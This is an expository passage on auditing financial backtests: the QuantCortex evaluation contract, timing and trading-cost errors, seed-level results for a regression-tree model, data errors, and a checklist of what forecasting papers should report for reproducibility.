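Significance tests can't help if the returns are wrong. *QuantCortex*, by Jimmy Chan and Kevin Lee, therefore sets out an evaluation contract before calculating any returns. The contract specifies when the portfolio trades, what its cash earns, what trades cost and how the software values holdings. An executable check is code that stops the run or reports an error when the calculation breaks one of these rules.

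| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| The model uses a price or a training outcome from after the decision | Compare the time at which each became available with the time of use |
| A new portfolio earns returns from before the trade | Require the trade to take place at a later close than the decision |
| The portfolio invests more money than it has | Reject negative weights and weights that add up to more than 1 |
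| Cash returns or trading costs are missing | Stop the calculation |
| Gains, costs and final wealth don't agree | Recalculate them and compare with examples worked by hand |

Another check is to change all prices after a certain date and see whether the portfolio chosen on that date stays the same. If the portfolio changes, future information has reached the model.

Chan and Lee use two assets to show the effect of a timing error. Both start at 100. By the next close, A has risen to 110 and B has fallen to 90, and both prices then stay the same. A rule that buys the recent winner after that close should earn nothing. If the software wrongly credits the rule with the return from before the purchase, the rule appears to earn 10%. With the same error, a rule that buys the recent loser appears to lose 10%. The error can therefore make a strategy look better or worse.

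Chan and Lee found the same with real funds when they kept every portfolio decision fixed and changed only the accounting. Crediting returns too early cut about seven percentage points from the average annual return of a rule that buys recent losers. On funds that track US industry sectors, the rule's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to 0.06. Leaving out trading costs moved a machine-learning model from second place to first on country funds.

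That model is a set of regression trees, which they trained with five seeds.

| Result | Sector funds | Country funds |
|---|---|---|
| Higher Sharpe ratio than an equally weighted portfolio with the same exposure | 1 of 5 seeds | 5 of 5 |
| Higher than a rule that buys every fund with a positive return over the past year | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Higher than a rule that buys the three strongest funds | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
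| Higher when trading costs are left out | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The effect of leaving out trading costs was much more consistent than the model's advantage, though all five seeds share the same market history.

The audit has limits. Chan and Lee couldn't calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio because one of the strategies is older than the audit and nobody knows how many versions came before it. They wrote the plan for the fund comparison before downloading the data, but the market history was already public. They also don't report how many errors the checks would catch in a collection of faulty programs.

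Some mistakes produce portfolios that follow every accounting rule. In the older strategy, QQQ was both a fund the strategy could hold and the benchmark for ranking the others. Its score should have been exactly zero, but rounding sometimes left a tiny positive number, which the strategy could turn into a large holding. The weights were still valid, but correcting the error raised the annual return from 2.05% to 2.53%.

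Wrong prices can pass the same checks. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* found that widely shared code for its Tokyo dataset adjusted for share splits in the wrong direction. The affected shares had 718 daily moves of more than 30% with no adjustment, 1,418 with the faulty adjustment and 16 with the correct one. Counting extreme moves would have revealed the mistake, which the team had made in its own earlier paper.

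### What a paper should report

Each item below helps readers detect or avoid a particular failure.

| Item to report | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Code | Readers have to guess the settings, as with the two different learning rates given by Michańków and colleagues |
| Data version, including the download date and price adjustments | A later download has different prices, or a faulty split adjustment goes unnoticed |
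| Split dates and any gaps | Training data overlap the test, or the researcher picks a favourable period |
| Search space for every model | The new model gets careful tuning while its rival gets a few poor settings |
| Number of trials, with their results | The best of 500 attempts looks like a single successful test |
| Seeds | Readers can't repeat a run or tell whether the result depends on one lucky seed |
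| Results of all runs | The lowest of 30 errors looks typical, and failed runs disappear |
| Persistence forecast on the same days | A network looks accurate although repeating today's price does better |
| Trading costs and the amount traded | A profit before costs hides a loss after them |
| Software versions and hardware | The same seed gives different numbers on another system, and nobody can find the cause |

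Some journals and conferences already require part of this list. Many finance journals have rules on sharing code and data, as Coqueret noted, but these may not cover the computing journals that publish most LSTM forecasts. In 2019, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, combined a checklist with code sharing and attempts by other researchers to reproduce its papers. Bailey and colleagues suggested that journal editors could also ask for the probability of backtest overfitting. Reporting the number of trials is harder to enforce than code sharing, because an editor can run shared code but can't see deleted experiments.

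There is little direct evidence that such requirements make published forecasts more reliable. Testing this would require comparing similar papers with and without the requirements. In the experiment by Menkveld and colleagues, results varied less among teams whose work was more reproducible, but those teams may also have been more careful in other ways.

Two cases show that disclosure can change a conclusion. Public code allowed Cakici and colleagues to test thousands of versions of a forecasting method, most of which did not match its published performance. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* re-scored its own earlier predictions over a longer period, and the result was no longer significant. Both checks depended on material that many papers don't provide. *QuantCortex*, for example, shares its code and summary results but not its prices or portfolio decisions, partly because Chan and Lee had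 not confirmed that the data provider allows it. Other researchers can check its accounting on artificial examples but can't fully reproduce its returns.
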